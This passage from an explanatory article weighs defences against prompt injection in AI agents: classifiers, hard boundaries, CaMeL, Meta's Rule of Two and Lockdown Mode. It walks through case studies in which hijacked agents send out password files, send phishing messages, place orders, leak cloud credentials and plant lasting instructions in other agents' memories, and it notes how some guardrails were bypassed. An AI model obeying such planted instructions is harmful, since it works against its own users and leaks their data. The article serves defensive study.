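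The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. If half of all agents resist every attempt and the other half give way 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each agent succeed against only about 43% of them. For a given average, variation between targets always lowers this share. An attacker who keeps sending near-identical text to one agent has a similar problem, since whatever blocked the first email will probably block the rest.

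An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, which raises the chance that it succeeds. Simakov did this on a small scale when she reworded the ticket that Cursor had refused, and Nasr and colleagues did it systematically, raising success rates from 1% or 2% to more than 95%. A text that works against one company may also work against others that use the same model and settings. Those companies' risks are then linked, so one attack can hit many of them at once even if the average success rate is low.

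Defenders can also learn from an attacker's attempts. David C pointed out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and advised developers to log tool calls and watch for failed ones. If a company notices the first ten suspicious emails and blocks the sender, the attacker may never make the other 90 attempts. The formula is therefore most worrying for an unattended agent with a public inbox, like the one Sharbat attacked.

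### Imperfect but useful

The British authorities and OpenAI both doubt that anyone will eliminate prompt injection. David C expects that, at best, defenders will reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks, and he told buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult.

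Both statements predate the good results of summer 2026, but those results do not contradict them. A test can show that certain attacks failed, but not that all attacks will. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is fail to prove a defence broken. David C limited his diagnosis to current language models, so it would not cover a future design that really separated instructions from data.

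Filters and training are still useful, and Sharbat's own comparison with antivirus software supports this. Companies run antivirus software even though they know it misses new malware, because it catches much of the old kind. Nasr and colleagues likewise recommended detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because these block some unsophisticated attacks. Someone who hides instructions on a web page for any agent that visits usually gets little feedback and cannot tailor the text to each target. A filter that blocks 99% of such an attacker's attempts prevents most of the harm.

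The same filter may only delay an attacker who has targeted a particular company. Bargury quoted the security tester Jason Haddix, who said a client had paid an "exorbitant" sum for guardrails that were then bypassed in 20 minutes. That is one anecdote, but it fits what Nasr and colleagues found when skilled people had time to attack defences.

How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the agent can do. A one-in-a-thousand failure may be acceptable in an agent that drafts replies for its user to check, but it is much harder to accept in one that can email out a whole customer database. David C suggested that developers judge this by asking what the worst outcome would be if they gave an attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

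## Do hard boundaries and agent security tools work?

Bargury took the idea of a hard boundary from the defence against SQL injection. Programmers use taint analysis, marking every point where untrusted text enters a program as a source and every database query as a sink. A tool then looks for any path from a source to a sink that skips the functions that make the text harmless. In some systems, engineers can prove that no such path exists. Bargury wrote for Zenity Labs that SQL injection is solved technically but remains an operational problem.

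No tool can trace how data moves through a language model. If an agent opens a document and then searches the web, nobody can tell whether words from the document went into the search, or whether the document prompted it. Bargury therefore wants developers to control how data moves outside the model. In his example, a component can search documents but not the web. Developers can also build an interface that never loads outside images, as Microsoft did with Copilot, which blocks the route Sharbat used to get data out of ChatGPT.

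Zenity notes on its company blog that the NCSC also recommends deterministic safeguards, which constrain what a model can do and do not depend on catching malicious text. Bargury gave a more practical reason for such safeguards, writing that strict control of data flow was the only thing that had kept his team from achieving zero-click attacks. That is one company's experience, but his team attacks both kinds of defence professionally.

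Sharbat advises builders to restrict who can trigger an agent, connect few tools, treat every source the agent reads as untrusted, and attack their own system before someone else does. The first two are hard limits that a builder can set in an afternoon. Attacking one's own system can find holes, but it can't show that none are left.

### CaMeL, a complete design

A component that can only read is safe but not much use by itself, because people want agents to act on what they read. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tackled this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request like this:

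1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, find the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When a line requires reading the notes, the interpreter gives them to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
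4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It might refuse to send a document to someone who could not already open it, or ask the user first.

Suppose the notes contain an instruction, planted by a stranger, to email out every file. The planning model never reads it. The second model may try to follow it but has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a false value, such as the attacker's address, and the label shows that this address came from the notes. CaMeL avoids having to trace data through a model by assuming that everything the second model reads influences everything it writes.

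The design guarantees that planted text cannot add steps to the plan or move data in ways the policy forbids, however badly the models behave. But someone has to write a good policy, and planted text can still falsify a summary that the user asked for.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for evaluating agents under attack. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL has particular trouble with tasks where the agent must read something to find out what to do, such as carrying out the to-do list in an email. The planning model can't plan for steps it has not seen, and the design is meant to prevent the email from supplying them.

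The loss therefore depends on the job. The customer service agent that Sharbat attacked goes through much the same steps for every email, so a fixed plan would suit it well. A general assistant would lose more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) reports such a loss after applying the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write out the whole task in advance, including branches for what might appear on the screen, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could still steer the agent into the wrong branch by changing what was on the screen.

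CaMeL's software also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of Python make it hard to check a plan before running it. This prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper still ranks CaMeL above a plain sandbox, which only limits what an agent can reach. If a sandbox permits email at all, a hijacked agent can put secrets into a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from.

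Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a simpler measure that needs no new architecture. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Because the third property includes changing things, the rule also covers attacks like the one on Einstein, which Willison's test misses.

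OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in February 2026, is an optional setting for ChatGPT users at high risk. It turns off some tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's server. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answer.

### The price in usefulness

Bargury's main complaint about hard boundaries was that they "nerf the agent". He compared imposing them to removing an entire organ in surgery out of caution. He also thought vendors were dropping them because of market pressure. Anthropic had been reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft had removed the links that Copilot generated, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent Operator in a separate experimental interface. All three limits were gone by the time he wrote in 2025.

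Vendors have added hard limits since then, but mostly ones that take little away from users or that users can choose to turn on. Lockdown Mode is optional. The AI company Perplexity stopped the agent in its Comet browser from opening files on the user's computer, but users can still open those files themselves.

Some agents are hard to limit without removing features people want. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page lists an attack in which Stav Cohen hijacked ChatGPT Atlas through a single comment planted on the social network X. The agent sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card. People want a browser agent to send messages and shop, so OpenAI can't simply remove those abilities. It could have software hold every order until the user approves it. The model couldn't override that hard boundary, but it would only work if the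 user checked each order carefully, and Simakov had already noted that approving everything is exhausting.

The objection that hard boundaries make agents less useful is sound for general agents that act on a person's behalf all over the web. It is much weaker for an agent with one job, because such an agent never needed most of the abilities a builder removes.

### When hard boundaries fail

Bargury listed ChatGPT's image-address check and Einstein's handling of tool results as hard boundaries, and he and Sharbat then presented ways around both at Black Hat. The bypasses are awkward for the proposal, but they did not surprise him. He had written "until someone finds a bypass" after each example and promised more at the conference.

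In both cases the developers had blocked one path and overlooked another. OpenAI's developers missed an image address that their check accepted, and Einstein's missed a conversation history that the model read later.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar failure in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. One AgentCore tool runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to isolate it, but the security company BeyondTrust got data out through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. AWS now recommends a different mode to customers who want complete control over traffic, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*.

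A hard boundary is therefore limited by its developers' knowledge of the paths. Bargury acknowledged that hard boundaries require full knowledge of the environment and work best inside a single vendor's ecosystem. This is a serious limitation because agents are popular largely for connecting many vendors' products. But a well-defined system has a limited number of paths, and a closed path stays closed until someone changes the software, while there is no known limit to the ways an attacker can phrase a request.

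### What held in Comet

Zenity's work on AI browsers comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of defence, because the same attack faced both. Zenity (2026) announced the attack on 3 March as part of PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browsers with built-in agents. In the main attack on Comet, described in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the victim receives a calendar invitation with planted instructions and asks Comet to accept the meeting. Comet follows the instructions, opens a file of passwords on the victim's computer and sends the contents to an outside website. Zenity called this zero-click, though VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* noted that the user still had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting.

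Perplexity's guardrails failed in two runs. In one, Comet warned the user only after the data had left, and in the other it gave no warning. The researchers had practised on their own accounts, revising the invitation until it worked reliably with a wide range of ordinary requests. An attacker who does this needs to send the victim only one invitation. A company is then less likely to notice failed attempts and block the sender, because those attempts happen on the attacker's own accounts. Perplexity might notice them, since Zenity Labs describes the practice runs as noisy.

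The hard boundary did better, although not at once. Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and on 23 January 2026 Perplexity issued a patch that stopped the agent from opening local files. Four days later Zenity found that a variant form of file address got past it. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. (Zenity's company blog says that the second patch came on the day of the report, but the dated record from its researchers says otherwise.)

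One bypass followed by a fix that held is a much better record than that of the classifiers Nasr and colleagues attacked. But it is only one case, and the company that found the flaw also checked the fix.

The block also protects only local files. A stranger's invitation can still reach Comet's model, and the agent still browses the web. PleaseFix included a way to steal credentials from the password manager 1Password through the browser, and preventing that was partly up to users. According to VPNCentral, 1Password advised them to switch off automatic sign-in and turn on controls that ask before filling in a password. Those controls may be hard boundaries, but they protect only users who know about them.

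Bargury called PleaseFix an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems and said "this is not a bug", as quoted in Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers*. He may be right about the hijacking, which Perplexity did not claim to have ended. But Perplexity addressed the file theft by changing the code, much as it would for a bug.

### What cloud permissions allow

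In October 2026 Sharbat and his colleague Lana Salameh published AgentCorruption, which concerns agents running on AgentCore. Cornelißen (2026) describes it in detail in *AgentCorruption*. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent like one a company might offer to the public, and got it to reveal its temporary AWS login credentials with one chat message. This was a direct prompt injection, because the attacker was the person chatting with the agent.

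AgentCore runs every agent in its own virtual machine, but the stolen credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer. How much damage they could do depended on the agent's role, meaning the set of permissions attached to it. The default role covered all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. With it the researchers could:

- download other agents' source code;
- call internal agents that were never supposed to be public;
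- read users' private conversations;
- retrieve the keys to connected services;
- plant lasting instructions in other agents' memories.

The last of these is the worst, because stolen credentials expire within hours but an altered memory remains, and employees keep talking to what looks like their usual company assistant.

If the builder had given the agent a narrow role of its own, the damage would have stopped at that one agent. Cloud permissions are as hard a boundary as any that Bargury describes, and the software enforced them correctly during this attack, but the permissions themselves were far too broad. Sharbat's advice to connect few tools would not have been enough here, because a builder who had connected only one harmless tool would still have given the agent all these powers without choosing to.

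AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. It closed Zenity's first report as "informative", and a spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". It responded similarly in the spring, when Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created overly broad roles. AWS said such roles "should never be used in a production system", according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

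AWS has a point, because customers could always have written narrower roles. But the default role shouldn't be one that nobody should use, and AWS now seems to agree. Zenity reported the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made it harder to steal the credentials, the first step of the attack, but Zenity found the role unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets.

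Permissions are also suited to the kind of proof that Bargury admired. In December 2026 Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, described an AWS system called Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to examine the access controls of AI agents (EconoTimes, *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls*). Such a proof could establish that an agent cannot reach another agent's memory, but not that the agent will sensibly use whatever it can reach.

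### Agent security products

Zenity advises customers to set hard boundaries first and then add guardrails to detect whatever the boundaries miss. It wrote that programmes that do the reverse "are building their architecture backwards". This advice fits the evidence from Comet and AgentCore. But the makers of those products supplied the decisive repairs themselves, so it is unclear what a customer gains by buying a separate tool.

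Agent security tools can help by taking inventory of a company's agents, since large companies often don't know which agents their staff have built. Zenity says its platform shows customers the components of each AgentCore agent, including its memory and tools, and advertises connecting how a customer configured an agent with what the agent does when it runs. Fixed rules are enough to find an inbox open to everyone or a role that covers a whole region, and customers can check whether the tool found them, so this is probably the part of the product they can trust most.

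Blocking attacks in progress is harder to assess. In its December 2025 announcement for AgentCore, Zenity promised that the product "blocks harmful behaviors deterministically". That is a hard boundary only if the product uses fixed rules to decide what is harmful, such as a rule that an agent may never email anyone outside the company. But Zenity also promised to catch "unsafe or anomalous actions", and elsewhere it advertises understanding an agent's "behavior and intent". No simple rule can recognise intent, so a model or some other statistical method presumably makes that judgement. If so, the block is deterministic but the decision to apply it is a soft boundary, and Bargury's objection that there will always be a counter-example applies to his own company's product.

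There appears to be no public, independent test of how many attacks Zenity's product stops. A useful test would let skilled attackers adapt to the product over many attempts, and would also measure how much legitimate work it blocks. Zenity's own figures would not be enough to show how well it works, because many developers reported near-zero attack success rates for defences that Nasr and colleagues then broke.

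Zenity has a clear commercial interest. It announced its protection for AgentCore in the same month it first reported a weakness in AgentCore to AWS, and it sells through AWS's marketplace. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, is sceptical of research by security vendors. His scepticism is justified because vendors choose which attacks to publish, give them alarming names and tend to recommend remedies that resemble their own products.

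None of this refutes an attack that other people can reproduce. Perplexity reproduced the attack on Comet and rated it critical. Unit 42 separately found the overly broad AgentCore roles, though its parent company also sells security products. AWS narrowed the role but disputed what to call the problem. Zenity's commercial interest is a much stronger reason to doubt the claim that customers need to buy another product. A company worried about AgentCorruption can start by giving each agent its own narrow role, which requires some work but no new software.
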